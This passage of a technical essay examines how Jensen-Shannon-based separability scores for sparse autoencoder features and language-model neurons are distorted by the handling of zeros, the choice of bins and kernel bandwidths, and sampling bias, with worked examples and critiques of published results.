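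The discrepancy is far too large to be explained by the L0 values coming from general text, even if features fire more often on news. An average of 0.650 would require at least a quarter of the 16,384 features, more than 4,200, to be active on a typical article. That is conceivable if Fereidouni and colleagues combined the activations of all the tokens in an article, for example by taking each feature's highest value. But in the parts-of-speech dataset the labels belong to single words, and the published score of 0.539 would require more than 2,900 active features per word, which is hard to believe.

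The published feature scores therefore almost certainly differ from what the JSD formula gives for all features with their zeros included. The scores most likely exclude the zeros, which would fit the paper's single-concept rule and its plots. They may instead average only over features that fire often, or the kernels that smooth the densities may have distorted the spikes at zero.

The ceiling also affects the comparison with neurons. The neurons of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.366 on AG News. With zeros kept, the average feature of either SAE could not reach a third of that, even if each feature responded cleanly to a single topic. The neurons would score much higher, but the gap would reflect sparsity more than interpretability. An SAE spreads its information over many features that each fire rarely. About a hundred are active at a time, and together they can identify a topic even if the average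 feature carries little information about the average text.

### Comparing firing rates alone

One can also go the other way and discard the magnitudes. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, does this with a quantity he calls the featurewise JSD. For two datasets with equal weight, in which a feature fires at rates p₁ and p₂, it is

j = h((p₁ + p₂)/2) − ½h(p₁) − ½h(p₂)

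This is the firing term for k = 2. Morise derives it as the mutual information between the dataset and whether the feature fires, and sums it over all features to measure how far apart two datasets are.

His aim is steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations, and he does not compare features with neurons. In the main experiment, he trained a TopK SAE that keeps 256 of 65,536 features active on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. He then looked for steering vectors that would move the features' firing rates towards those measured on a target set of questions, such as questions about causes or about alternatives. A second language model judged whether the steered model asked the intended kind of question. At the best setting for each kind, the steered model did so more than 90% of the time for four of the seven kinds. On six of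 the seven, the method beat a baseline that ranks features by their standardised difference in activation. Firing rates evidently carry a good deal of usable information, but the two methods differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that magnitudes are useless.

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, offer further evidence from image models. Their score, which needs no concept labels, takes pairs of images that activate a given feature and measures how many other active features the two share, using only which features are on. They compared it with an existing score based on how similar such images are according to a separate image-recognition model. For SAEs trained on the vision model DINOv3, the two scores had a correlation above 0.75 across features in 16 of 18 configurations. The correlation varied more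 for SAEs trained on CLIP, a model of images and text.

For a feature like A, or like the sports detector that fires on 90% of sports texts, using only firing rates loses nothing. It also removes the need to estimate a density and choose bins and kernels. But it misses a feature that fires on most texts but more strongly on some. Feature 332 of the 16k SAE, one of the examples Fereidouni and colleagues plot for AG News, may be one. It was active, with values between 12 and 27, on all six mixed-topic articles they list, which come from business, sports and world news. They devised the separability score to capture such differences.

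The loss is worse for dense units, because "firing" has no natural meaning for them. If we count unit B as firing when it is above zero, it fires on 84% of sports texts and 50% of the others. Its firing term is 0.071 bits, so counting only whether B fires discards 42% of its information and lowers its score from 0.25 to 0.19. If we add 10 to all of B's activations, they separate the topics just as well as before, but B is then above zero on practically every text and its score is 0.

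Real neurons show both problems. Neuron 1621 in the final residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has values on both sides of zero, and was positive on three of the same six articles. Neuron 593's values are all far above zero, so it would score 0 however they varied. Fereidouni and colleagues encountered this issue when they counted the features that were non-zero for every concept. They left out neurons because all neurons are active on all inputs.

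A different threshold helps somewhat. Filus and Pokuciński count a feature as on when its activation exceeds its own average over the training data. For a feature that fires on 1% of inputs, that average is a hundredth of its typical positive value, so nearly every firing still counts. For unit B, the rule would set the threshold at 0.25 and give a score of 0.20, and adding a constant to B would not change the score. But thresholding would still discard over a third of B's information and none of A's, so any comparison based on firing alone is biased towards features.

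### Choosing a treatment

The best argument for dropping zeros is that people interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it fires. A cricket feature is just as clear if it is zero on football articles, and a score that is lower because of those zeros is measuring how common cricket is. Bricken and colleagues put more weight on specificity than on sensitivity for a related reason. But if specificity is the goal, information per firing measures it directly. Adding stray firings to unit A lowers information per firing from 2 bits to 1.5, while the separability score without zeros drops from 1 to 0.

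Keeping the zeros lets us score every unit the same way on the same texts. It needs no special rule for units that fire on a single concept, and adding a constant to a neuron does not change the result. The scores correctly measure how much one unit reveals about one text. But they do not show that neurons are more interpretable, because the ceiling for sparse units would produce low scores even for perfect features.

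Firing rates alone are a reasonable basis for comparing one SAE with another if few of their features are active on most inputs, but they are a poor basis for comparing features with neurons. An estimator that separates the firing and magnitude terms would at least show which one a gap comes from.

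## How do bins and kernels change the score?

The examples so far used exact distributions. Researchers only have samples, so they must estimate the distribution from them, usually with a histogram or a kernel density estimate. Both methods work well for neurons with bell-shaped activation distributions. But when features are almost always zero, the standard ways of choosing bins and bandwidths can give a perfect feature a score of 0 and a useless one a high score.

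### Histograms and kernel density estimates

A histogram divides the range of activations into bins of width w. If there are n activations in total, the estimated density in a bin is

f̂ = (number of values in the bin) / (n w)

A kernel density estimate instead adds up small bumps K, one for each observed value:

f̂(x) = (1 / nh) Σ K((x − xⱼ)/h)

K is usually a Gaussian curve, and h, the bandwidth, is its standard deviation.

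Both methods assume that the true density hardly changes over the bin width w or the kernel bandwidth h, so we can estimate the density at x from the values near x. With more data, we can use narrower bins or kernels, and the estimate converges to the true density.

If a feature is zero on 99% of texts, a histogram with bins of width w has a height of 0.99/w at zero, which is 9.9 for bins of width 0.1 and 99 for bins of width 0.01. The height depends only on the bin width and keeps growing as the bins narrow, because a spike has no density to estimate.

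### Subtracting two large numbers

The same problem affects entropy. A Gaussian bump with bandwidth h has an entropy of log₂(4.13h) bits, so each time we halve the bandwidth, the estimated entropy of a feature that is 99% zeros falls by almost one bit, with no lower limit. The bandwidth terms cancel in the JSD, as shown earlier, but the cancellation has to be nearly perfect.

Unit A fires on 4% of sports texts and on no other texts. If its positive activations have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the bandwidth around the zeros is 0.01, the entropy of the averaged distribution is −4.44 bits and the average of the four entropies is −4.46 bits. The JSD is the difference, 0.02 bits, so an error of half a percent in either value would be larger than the JSD itself.

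Errors of that size are easy to make. A program that computes these entropies typically evaluates the density at evenly spaced points and adds up the results. If the points are 0.1 apart and one falls exactly on zero, the sum counts the zeros almost four times, but if zero falls midway between two points, the sum omits them.

Using the same histogram bins for every concept avoids this, although someone still has to choose the bins. The bin width then cancels exactly, so the JSD depends only on the share of values in each bin.

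### Rules that give a width of zero

Most software chooses the bin width with a formula. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, offers several, including the Freedman–Diaconis rule:

w = 2 · IQR / n^(1/3)

The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the data. A few extreme values hardly affect it. But if a feature fires on fewer than 25% of inputs, both percentiles are zero, so the IQR and the bin width are zero too.

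A common formula for kernel bandwidths, Silverman's rule of thumb, has the same weakness:

h = 0.9 · min(σ, IQR/1.34) · n^(−1/5)

Here σ is the standard deviation. When the IQR is zero, the minimum is zero, and the kernel formula divides by zero.

When the width is zero, NumPy uses a single bin. Every activation of every concept then falls in that bin, so the estimated distributions are identical and the JSD is exactly 0. With AG News-sized classes, the rule would give unit B about 160 bins and a score close to its true 0.25. Unit A would get one bin and a score of 0 instead of 0.10. Any other feature that fires on fewer than a quarter of the texts would also score 0, however well it tracks a topic.

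NumPy's "auto" setting is safer because it uses Sturges' rule when the Freedman–Diaconis width is zero. Sturges' rule divides the range into about log₂ n + 1 bins. For 120,000 texts, that is 18 bins, enough to separate A's zeros from its firings.

When a feature fires on just over 25% of texts, the Freedman–Diaconis rule can instead produce too many bins. For example, a feature from a ReLU SAE might fire on 26% of 120,000 texts, with exponentially distributed positive values averaging 10. Its 75th percentile is about 0.4, so the bins are only 0.016 wide and the rule produces more than 6,000 of them, compared with one bin if the firing rate were just under 25%.

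### A published use of the rule

*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) used the Freedman–Diaconis rule on SAE features. The method finds differences between two large collections of images, such as dogs with surfboards in one and dogs with motorcycles in the other. It passes each image through the vision model CLIP and then through an SAE with about 20 active features per image. For each feature, it computes the JSD between the activations in the two collections. It then translates the highest-scoring features into words, as candidate differences between the collections.

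The rule should fail for almost every feature if it is applied to all activations. The firing rates add up to about 20, so at most about 80 of the well over a thousand features can fire on a quarter of the images or more. Flora and colleagues also discard the most active 10% of features, which probably removes most of those 80.

With one bin per feature, all the Jensen-Shannon divergences would be 0 and the ranking would be arbitrary. But on the paper's benchmark, the method's best guesses had an average similarity of 0.55 to the correct answers, compared with 0.30 for an earlier method based on image captions. The program must therefore do something else. It may use a fallback like Sturges' rule or leave out the zeros. The paper does not explain how it treats zeros or an interquartile range of zero, or whether the two collections share the same bins.

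One finding hints that the zeros are included. Flora and colleagues found that the features with the highest JSD often represented broad concepts, and they added a filter to favour more specific ones. Including zeros could explain this, because a rare feature's maximum JSD is then low. But broad concepts may simply have differed more between the collections.

The number of bins matters less in Flora and colleagues' work than in a comparison with neurons, because they rank features only against other features. It could still favour some features over others if their firing rates differ.

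### Smearing the zeros

A program can avoid a bandwidth of zero by using the standard deviation alone, which is positive if the feature fires even once. A common choice of bandwidth is h = σ · n^(−1/5). The kernel then replaces the spike at zero with a bell curve, half of which lies below zero, although feature activations are never negative.

A kernel can also misplace the half of the zeros' mass that it spreads above zero. A JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1 never takes a value between 0 and 1. Suppose it fires on 20% of 330 messages, about the number of test messages per concept in the Emotions dataset, and its positive values exceed the threshold by an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 10. The bandwidth is then about 2. The kernel puts half of the zeros' mass below zero, 19% in the gap between 0 and 1, and 31% above the threshold, where it mixes with real firings. About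 a quarter of the firings are within two bandwidths of zero, so the estimate can't clearly separate them from the zeros.

If every concept has the same bandwidth, smearing can only lower the score. Replacing each value with a Gaussian bump has the same effect as adding random noise to the activations, and noise cannot make concepts easier to tell apart. The score drops only slightly if the firings are far from zero, as they are for unit A.

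### Different settings for different concepts

Choosing the bandwidth separately for each concept is more dangerous, because it can create false differences. Suppose a feature fires on 4% of the texts in two classes and 1% in the other two, and its nonzero activations have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in every class. With zeros kept, its true score is 0.06. Its standard deviation over all texts is about 2 in the first two classes and 1 in the others, so the bandwidth is twice as large in the first two. Smoothing then turns the zeros, which have the same value in every class, into wide bell curves in the first two classes and narrow ones in the others. That alone adds about 0.13 bits to the JSD, and the score rises to about 0.26, slightly above unit B's.

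More data would not help. Both bandwidths would shrink, but one would still be twice the other, and the JSD between two bell curves with the same centre depends only on the ratio of their widths.

The same error barely changes a dense neuron's score. With 30,000 texts per class, the bandwidth is about an eighth of the neuron's standard deviation, so the bumps have little effect on the overall shape. If a neuron has the same Gaussian distribution in all four classes, doubling the bandwidth in two of them raises its score from 0 to about 0.01.

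This matters for the published comparison because Fereidouni and colleagues' concept-removal method stores separate bins and a separate bandwidth for each combination of unit and concept. If they used the same densities for the separability score and included the zeros, the feature scores would be too high and the neuron scores almost unaffected. This might also explain how the features exceeded the ceiling for sparse units, though that is a conjecture. In a class where a feature never fires, the standard deviation is zero. If the program then substitutes a tiny bandwidth, that class will have a narrow spike that looks completely different from the wider spike of a class with a few firings.

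Using separate histogram bins for each concept can also distort the score. Suppose a feature has the same true activation distribution for two concepts and fires on 1% of each concept's texts, but the largest sampled value is 15 for one concept and 30 for the other. If each range is divided into 100 bins, the second concept's bins are twice as wide, so its zeros are spread over twice the distance. The two estimated densities then have a JSD of about 0.31 bits out of a possible 1, which gives a score of about 0.55, even though the feature does not distinguish the concepts. Computing one set of bins from the pooled data and reusing it for every concept avoids this problem, and NumPy's documentation includes an example.

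### One extreme value

Even with shared bins, a single extreme activation can distort the score if the bins have equal width and cover the full range. Unit A's activations normally reach about 16, so 18 bins are each about 0.9 wide, and its firings fall well above the first bin, which holds the zeros. If one text produces an activation of 400, the bins become about 22 wide, every other firing falls into the first bin, and the score drops from 0.10 to 0.003.

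Residual-stream neurons can have extreme values too, but their scores fall less. If one text gives unit B an activation of 100, most of B's values fall into the lowest two of the 18 bins, which meet at about 1.4. These two bins still separate high activations from low ones, so B's score drops only from 0.25 to about 0.18. A feature's score can drop more because its most important boundary, between zero and the smallest nonzero activation, is at the very bottom of the range.

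The Freedman–Diaconis rule keeps B's bins narrow despite the outlier, since one value does not affect the IQR. NumPy then covers the whole range with bins of that width, so B gets about 1,750 bins instead of 160, and most of them are empty.

### Bandwidths that are too small

Very narrow bumps create a different error. If the bandwidth is so small that no two bumps overlap, the JSD of k concepts is log₂ k, its maximum, whatever the true distributions are. With n values per concept, the entropy of each concept's estimate is log₂ n plus the entropy of a single bump. The average of the k estimates contains kn bumps, so its entropy is log₂(kn) plus the entropy of a single bump. The JSD is the difference, log₂(kn) − log₂ n = log₂ k.

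Hoyos-Osorio and Sánchez-Giraldo (2024), in *The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, observed this effect in a related measure. Their estimator compares samples through a matrix of pairwise similarities instead of computing a density, but the similarities also depend on a bandwidth. They drew samples from two Cauchy distributions, which are bell-shaped with very heavy tails, spaced so that the true JSD was half its maximum. Large bandwidths made the estimate too low. With a limited number of samples, shrinking the bandwidth towards zero raised it to the maximum.

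They call this trivial maximisation, because anyone who tunes the bandwidth to maximise the divergence will get this result. Their basic estimator had this problem in a test with 512 samples from each distribution. A modified version, which replaces the logarithm in the entropy with the first few terms of a series, tracked the true value. Separability scores should therefore not be computed with the bandwidth that separates the concepts most clearly.

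This error affects features and neurons differently, and which one benefits depends on how zeros are treated. All of a feature's zeros are at the same point, so their bumps overlap at any bandwidth. If zeros count, a feature that fires on 1% of the texts in every class and is unrelated to the topic cannot score above 0.10, however small the bandwidth is, while an equally uninformative neuron can reach 1.

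If we drop the zeros, the feature's score can also reach 1, and it does so before the neuron's as we reduce the bandwidth. In a class of 30,000 texts, the feature has only 300 positive values, compared with the neuron's 30,000 values. Relative to their spread, the feature's values are about a hundred times further apart, so its bumps stop overlapping at a bandwidth about a hundred times larger, when the neuron's still overlap heavily.

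### How many bins?

Too few bins merge activations that ought to be separate, and this discretisation error lowers the JSD. Too many bins leave only a few values in each, so chance differences between concepts look real. This sampling error usually raises the estimated JSD.

Chen and Khisti (2026) analyse this trade-off in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, for a method that detects machine-written text. The method sorts each token into one of b categories by how improbable it is under a language model, counts the transitions from each token's category to the next token's, and compares the resulting tables for human and machine text. Chen and Khisti prove that with suitable category boundaries, the discretisation error is at most a constant divided by b. Their bound on the sampling error grows roughly as b^(3/2)/√N, where N is the number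 of transitions counted. The two bounds balance when b is proportional to N^(1/5).

That exponent does not directly apply to histograms of activations, because a transition table has b² entries to estimate and a histogram has only b. The proof also assumes that no category is much rarer than average, whereas a sparse feature can have 99% of its values in a single bin. For ordinary histograms of smooth data, the best number of bins grows as n^(1/3), according to NumPy's documentation. Depending on the exponent, a feature with 300 active samples should have 2.5 to 4.6 times fewer bins for its positive values than a neuron with 30,000.

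A fixed number of bins does not account for this. The table gives the average number of non-zero values per bin for one concept, assuming the feature fires at the average rate for the 16k SAE with an L0 of 116.

| Unit and dataset | Non-zero values | 18 bins | 160 bins | 2,048 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, AG News | 30,000 | 1,667 | 188 | 15 |
| Feature, AG News | about 210 | 12 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
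| Feature, Emotions | about 19 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Fereidouni and colleagues use 2,048 bins for every unit. In an earlier version of their paper, they write that more bins make the estimated distributions more accurate but require more computation. This is correct for their method, because binning only saves time and the kernel smooths the distribution afterwards. In a plain histogram, 2,048 bins would leave about 90% or more of the bins empty for a feature with 210 active samples. If the zeros were left out, even a feature unrelated to the topics would get a high score, because the occupied bins would often contain samples from only one class.

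Using few bins favours features instead. Two bins split slightly above zero compare only firing rates, so unit A loses no information and unit B loses 42%. With ten equal bins across its range, B would lose less than 10%. Features and neurons therefore have different errors even when they share the same bins. How much sampling error inflates each score depends mainly on the unit's number of active samples.

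## How does the number of samples bias the score?

The plug-in estimate of the JSD is usually too high, so even a unit unrelated to the concepts gets a positive score. The average score of such a unit, called the noise floor, depends on how many activation values we have for it. If we drop the zeros from features, we have far fewer values for them than for neurons.

Neuroscientists met the same problem when measuring how much information the electrical pulses of brain cells, called spikes, carry about a stimulus. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (Ince, Schultz and Panzeri, 2015) gives an example in which two stimuli produce the same distribution of responses. In a simulation with 40 trials per stimulus, large responses happened to be more common for the first stimulus, so the responses seemed to carry information about which stimulus was present.

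### Why the error goes upwards

Observed frequencies are correct on average, but they are usually more uneven than the true probabilities, which lowers the entropy. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) give a short proof in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average of their entropies. Over many repeated samples, the observed frequencies average out to the true distribution P, so the plug-in entropies average at most H(P).

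The JSD is a convex function of the k distributions taken together, so for any fixed set of bins, the plug-in JSD is on average at least as large as the true JSD between the binned distributions. This holds whether or not a unit responds to the concepts.

### A formula for unrelated units

To find the size of the bias, take n values that fall into B bins with true probabilities pⱼ and observed frequencies p̂ⱼ. A second-order expansion of the entropy, in nats (units of natural logarithm, each worth 1.44 bits), gives

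H(p̂) ≈ H(p) + (a term that averages to zero) − ½ Σ (p̂ⱼ − pⱼ)²/pⱼ

The squared error (p̂ⱼ − pⱼ)² averages pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/n, so the last term averages −Σ(1 − pⱼ)/(2n), which is −(B − 1)/(2n).

Now take k classes with N/k values each and a unit with the same distribution in all of them. The average of the k class entropies is too low by k(B − 1)/(2N). The entropy of the averaged distribution draws on all N values, so it is too low by only (B − 1)/(2N). The JSD is the second entropy minus the first, which leaves

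bias ≈ (k − 1)(B − 1)/(2N) nats

B counts only the bins that the unit's values occupy. Ince and colleagues give a more general formula in which each class can have its own number of occupied bins. It reduces to this one when all classes occupy the same bins.

The same result also follows from treating the JSD as a log-likelihood ratio, as Ré and Azad (2014) do in *Generalization of Entropy Based Divergence Measures for Symbolic Sequence Analysis*. This ratio measures how much better the data fit separate distributions for each class than a common one. If the classes do not really differ, then by a standard theorem, 2N times this improvement per value approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (k − 1)(B − 1) degrees of freedom. The mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so the average JSD is again (k − 1)(B − 1)/(2N). Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues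 (2002) had already approximated the mean, variance and distribution of the JSD for random sequences in *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence*.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, derive the two-class version to detect changes in the data behind credit-risk models. They simulated 10,000 pairs of samples from identical distributions with ten bins and found an average JSD of 0.0023 nats. They report a size of 500 for each sample, but the formula gives 0.0045 nats for samples of 500 and 0.0023 for samples of 1,000, so the reported size is probably a mistake.

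### The noise floor of a neuron and of a feature

For four classes of 30,000 texts each, as in AG News, and a histogram with 64 bins, the formula gives a bias of 3 × 63/(2N), or 94.5/N nats.

A neuron unrelated to the topics has 120,000 values, so its average JSD is 0.0008 nats. Dividing this JSD by the maximum for four classes (ln 4, or 1.386 nats) and taking the square root gives a noise floor of about 0.024.

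If we drop the zeros, a feature that fires on 1% of texts has only 1,200 values. Its average JSD is 0.079 nats and its noise floor is about 0.24. That floor is almost the same as unit B's score of 0.25, which reflects a real difference between sports and the other topics.

Sheintuch and colleagues saw this dependence on activity in simulated place cells, whose true information they knew. The naive estimate was too high, and by more for cells that fired less. Ince and colleagues warn of a related error in comparing neural codes. A given number of spikes can occur in many temporal patterns, so a code based on spike timing has many more possible responses than one based on spike counts. Its estimated information therefore has a larger upward bias, which can make timing seem important when it is not. The two codes differ in the number of bins, B, whereas features and neurons differ in the number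 of samples, N. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* confirms in simulated spike counts that the bias grows with B and shrinks with N.

### What the square root does

The feature's bias is 5.7% of the maximum JSD, but taking the square root raises it to 24% of the scale. The neuron's bias rises from 0.06% to 2.4%. The square root reduces the ratio between the two biases from about 100 to about 10, but it widens the gap between them from 6 to 21 percentage points.

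The effect is largest for low scores. The same bias raises a true score of 0.5 to an estimated score of about 0.55, and a true score of 0.25 to about 0.35. Unit B's score, which is based on 120,000 values, rises only from 0.248 to 0.249.

In *Spatial—Molecular Information Analysis Based on Histopathological Geometry*, Tsuruyama (2026) measured how much a cell's distance from a tumour reveals about whether it carries a certain protein, and got 0.0302 nats from 567 cells. Simulations with the same number of cells and no relation between distance and protein gave an average of 0.00825 nats. This average, which comes from noise alone, is 27% of the measured value, or 52% if we take the square root of both.

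Even a sample that seems large enough for measuring information can leave a noticeable noise floor. In one of Ince and colleagues' simulations, the bias became negligible once there were 32 times as many trials per stimulus as possible responses. With 64 bins, that ratio would require 2,048 active samples per topic, which means a firing rate of almost 7%. At most a tenth of the features in the 16k SAE with an L0 of 116 can fire that often, and a feature that did would still have a noise floor of 0.09.

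Averaging over units does not remove the bias, as Ince and colleagues point out for neurons with similar characteristics. The scores of unrelated features that fire 1,200 times vary around their floor with a standard deviation of only about 0.012. An average over 16,384 independent features of this kind would have a standard error of about 0.0001, but it would still be wrong by 0.24.

Uneven firing rates make this worse. Suppose half of an SAE's features fire on 1.9% of texts and half on 0.1%, so that the average is still 1%. The two groups have floors of about 0.18 and 0.73, so the SAE's average floor is about 0.45.

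### When the formula fails

The expansion assumes that the expected count in each bin is not too small. Karasan and Hekimoğlu set the minimum at 5 per bin in each sample, or 10 to be safe. The feature with 1,200 active samples has 300 per class, or 4.7 per bin if the bins are equally likely, which is just below the minimum. An exact calculation gives this feature a floor of 0.25, slightly above the expansion's 0.24.

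With less data, the formula can be badly wrong. For a histogram with 2,048 bins and 210 active samples per class, it gives a bias of 3.7 nats, more than twice the maximum possible. If the bins are equally likely, the true average bias is about 1.2 nats, which gives an unrelated feature a score of about 0.93.

Stewart (2019), in *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, gives the next term in the bias of the plug-in entropy:

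(1/(12n²)) · (1 − Σ 1/pⱼ)

This term contains 1/pⱼ, so rare bins dominate it. Equal-width bins over a bell-shaped distribution produce many rare bins in the tails, and the leading term gives a bin with an expected count of 0.03 the same weight as one with an expected count of 300. The number of bins that hold at least one value is a better choice for B, although Ince and colleagues note that this number is usually too low.

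The bias also does not always shrink in proportion to 1/N. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (Shade and Altmann, 2023) reports that the bias of the ordinary JSD between the word frequencies of two texts shrinks more slowly than 1/N. Longer texts keep adding rare words, so the number of occupied categories grows with the sample. Activations with a long upper tail could behave similarly if the bins have a fixed width.

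### Keeping the zeros

If we keep the zeros, a feature has as many values as a neuron. With one bin for the zeros and 64 for the positive values, the formula gives 3 × 64/240,000, or 0.0008 nats, and the noise floor is 0.024 again.

The firing rate r̄ drops out of the formula because it cancels in the magnitude term. The JSD among the positive values has a bias of (k − 1) × 63/(2r̄N), which is large when r̄ is small, but the magnitude term multiplies this JSD by r̄. For very rare features the floor is even lower, because most of their bins are empty. An unrelated feature with 20 firings among 120,000 texts cannot score much above 0.013, however its firings are distributed.

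Even when the floors are equal, a sparse feature's score is less reliable than a neuron's. A feature that fires on 1% of texts can score at most 0.10 with its zeros included, so a floor of 0.024 takes up almost a quarter of its range, compared with 2.4% of a neuron's. Comparing only firing rates reduces the number of bins to two, which lowers the floor to 0.003.

### Smoothing and the effective number of bins

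Kernel smoothing reduces the noise because nearby points on the smoothed curve cannot vary independently. A chance cluster of values raises the estimate at all points within about a bandwidth of it, whereas each bin of a histogram has its own error. When the bandwidth h is small compared with the spread of the data, a Gaussian kernel estimate has the same variance as a histogram with bins of width 2√π · h, or about 3.5h. Dividing the range of the data by this width gives a rough effective number of bins to use as B.

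With the bandwidth h = σ · n^(−1/5) from the previous section, a feature with 300 active samples per class has an h of about 0.32 standard deviations, so a range of six standard deviations contains only about five effective bins. This lowers the feature's noise floor from 0.24 to about 0.06. For a neuron with 30,000 values per class, h is 0.13 standard deviations, which gives about 13 effective bins and a floor of about 0.01. The feature's floor is still higher, but now only by about 0.05.

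The noise in Fereidouni and colleagues' density estimates therefore depends much more on the unreported bandwidth than on the 2,048 bins.

### Features that fire only a few times

The single-concept rule, which sets a unit's score to 1 if all its activations belong to one concept, has a sampling bias of its own. Take a feature that is unrelated to four equally common classes and fires on n texts. The first firing falls in some class, and each of the others falls in the same class with probability ¼. The feature therefore scores 1 with probability

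(¼)^(n−1) = 4^(1−n)

If firings fall at random among four equally likely classes, the probability that they all land in the same class is 1 for a single firing, 1 in 4 for two, 1 in 16 for three, and about 1 in 260,000 for ten. In DBpedia, which has 14 classes, two firings agree by chance only 1 time in 14.

Every 1% of features that fire exactly once adds 0.01 to the SAE's average score, whatever those features represent. Features that fire very rarely are more common in a small dataset or a wide SAE. A feature with a firing rate of 1 in 10,000 would fire about 12 times on the AG News training set, but only once or twice on the Emotions training set.

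If the two firings fall in different classes, the rule does not apply, but the other two classes have no values from which to estimate a density. The published definition does not cover this case.

### Classes with unequal numbers of values

The JSD in the separability score gives every concept the same weight, even if some have far fewer values. If class i has nᵢ values, the same derivation gives

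bias ≈ (k − 1)(B − 1)/(2k²) · Σ 1/nᵢ

For two classes, this is the mean of the distribution that Karasan and Hekimoğlu derived. The sum of 1/nᵢ depends mostly on the smallest classes. If 900 of a feature's 1,200 active samples come from one class and 100 from each of the others, the floor given by the formula rises from 0.24 to 0.36.

One could weight each class by its number of values, as Ré and Azad do for DNA sequences of different lengths. The bias then depends only on the total N, but the score no longer treats the concepts as equally frequent.

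Even if the classes have the same number of texts, a selective feature has unequal numbers of active samples. The version of unit A that fires on 4% of sports texts and 0.1% of the others, with the same magnitudes everywhere, has a true score of 0 when zeros are dropped. But it has 1,200 active samples in sports and 30 in each other class, so with 64 equally likely bins its estimated score would average about 0.65. The bias raises the score of a feature that prefers one topic, although dropping zeros is supposed to exclude that preference from the score. It would just as readily raise the score of an unselective feature that rarely fires.

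### Tokens from the same document

All these calculations assume that the values are independent. Using one activation per article roughly satisfies this assumption, but using every token does not, because tokens in the same article share a subject, an author and often the same words. Ré and Azad note that the standard JSD also treats each symbol in a sequence as independent of the others. Dependence between neighbours can matter a great deal. When they used the JSD to find where pieces of DNA from different bacteria had been joined, taking the preceding symbols into account cut the average error for one pair of species from 3,400 to 1,959 positions.

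A formula from survey statistics roughly estimates the effect on the noise floor. If each document supplies m values with a correlation of ρ between them, N values are equivalent to N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose a feature's 1,200 active samples come from 30 articles, 40 from each, with a correlation of 0.1. They are then equivalent to about 245 independent samples, and the feature's noise floor rises from 0.24 to about 0.53.

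Because of dependence, the single-concept rule can also apply to features that fire many times. If a feature fires only on 50 tokens of one sports article, all its activations must have the same label, so it scores 1. If the 50 firings were independent, the probability of this would be about 3 in 10³⁰ by the formula above. A control that shuffles labels between individual tokens would not detect the problem, because tokens from the same document would no longer share a label.

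The word-level datasets may have a similar weakness. Most words have the same part of speech nearly every time they occur, so a feature that responds only to one particular noun could fire on 40 examples, all of them nouns. Those 40 examples count as only one when testing whether the feature responds to nouns in general.

### Lower L0 and higher scores

At equal width, a lower L0 means fewer active samples per feature, which raises the noise floor if the score ignores zeros. The higher published scores at lower L0 could therefore reflect a real gain in separation, this bias, or both.

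The table compares the published AG News scores with the noise floor of a plain histogram that has 64 equally likely bins and no zeros. The numbers of active samples are averages for the 120,000 training articles, assuming that features fire as often on news as on general text.

| SAE | Active samples per feature | Noise floor | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k, L0 285 | about 2,090 | 0.18 | 0.567 |
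| 16k, L0 116 | about 850 | 0.30 | 0.650 |
| 65k, L0 197 | about 360 | 0.48 | 0.626 |
| 65k, L0 93 | about 170 | 0.66 | 0.709 |

The floor and the score rise together among SAEs of the same width, but not across widths. Features in the 65k SAE with an L0 of 197 have fewer than half as many active samples as those in the 16k SAE with an L0 of 116. If sampling bias alone determined the ranking, the 65k SAE's features would score higher, but they score lower on AG News, Emotions and NER.

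The Emotions scores are also evidence against a very large bias. The 16k SAE with an L0 of 116 averages about 19 active samples per class. With that many samples, the same 64-bin histogram would give an unrelated feature a score of about 0.78, but the published average for this SAE is only 0.431. Fereidouni and colleagues must therefore have smoothed the densities heavily, kept the zeros or averaged over features that fire more often. With the bandwidth σ · n^(−1/5), an unrelated feature would score somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2. A bias of that size could account for some of the differences of 0.04 to 0.11 between SAEs of equal width, but not for most of the 0.28 gap between features and neurons on AG News.

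## Do different divergence measures rank units alike?

The JSD is one of several measures of how well a unit separates concepts. Others include the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Wasserstein distance, the area under the ROC curve and precision. Each compares two groups of texts, here the sports articles and all the others. The table gives the scores for units A and B and for three features from the earlier discussion of zeros. The calculations include the zeros and use exact distributions. Positive activations have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, except that the fourth unit's mean is 12 on sports articles.

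| Unit | KL divergence (bits) | Wasserstein distance ÷ standard deviation | AUROC | Precision in top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fires on 4% of sports, 0% elsewhere | infinite | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| A with stray firings: 4% of sports, 0.1% elsewhere | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Good detector: 90% of sports, 1% elsewhere | 5.51 | 2.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Fires on 1% of every class, more strongly in sports | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
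| B: dense, mean one standard deviation higher in sports | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

A ranks above B on KL divergence and precision but below B on Wasserstein distance and AUROC. Those last two measures rank all five units in the same order as the separability score with zeros kept, which was 0.25 for B and 0.10 for A. None of the four measures gives the same order as the separability score with zeros dropped.

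### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pⱼ log₂(Pⱼ/Qⱼ)

If P describes a unit's activations on sports articles and Q its activations on all other articles, each logarithm is the evidence that one activation gives for "sports" over "not sports". The KL divergence averages this evidence over sports articles, so it measures how strongly the unit's activation indicates that a sports article is about sports.

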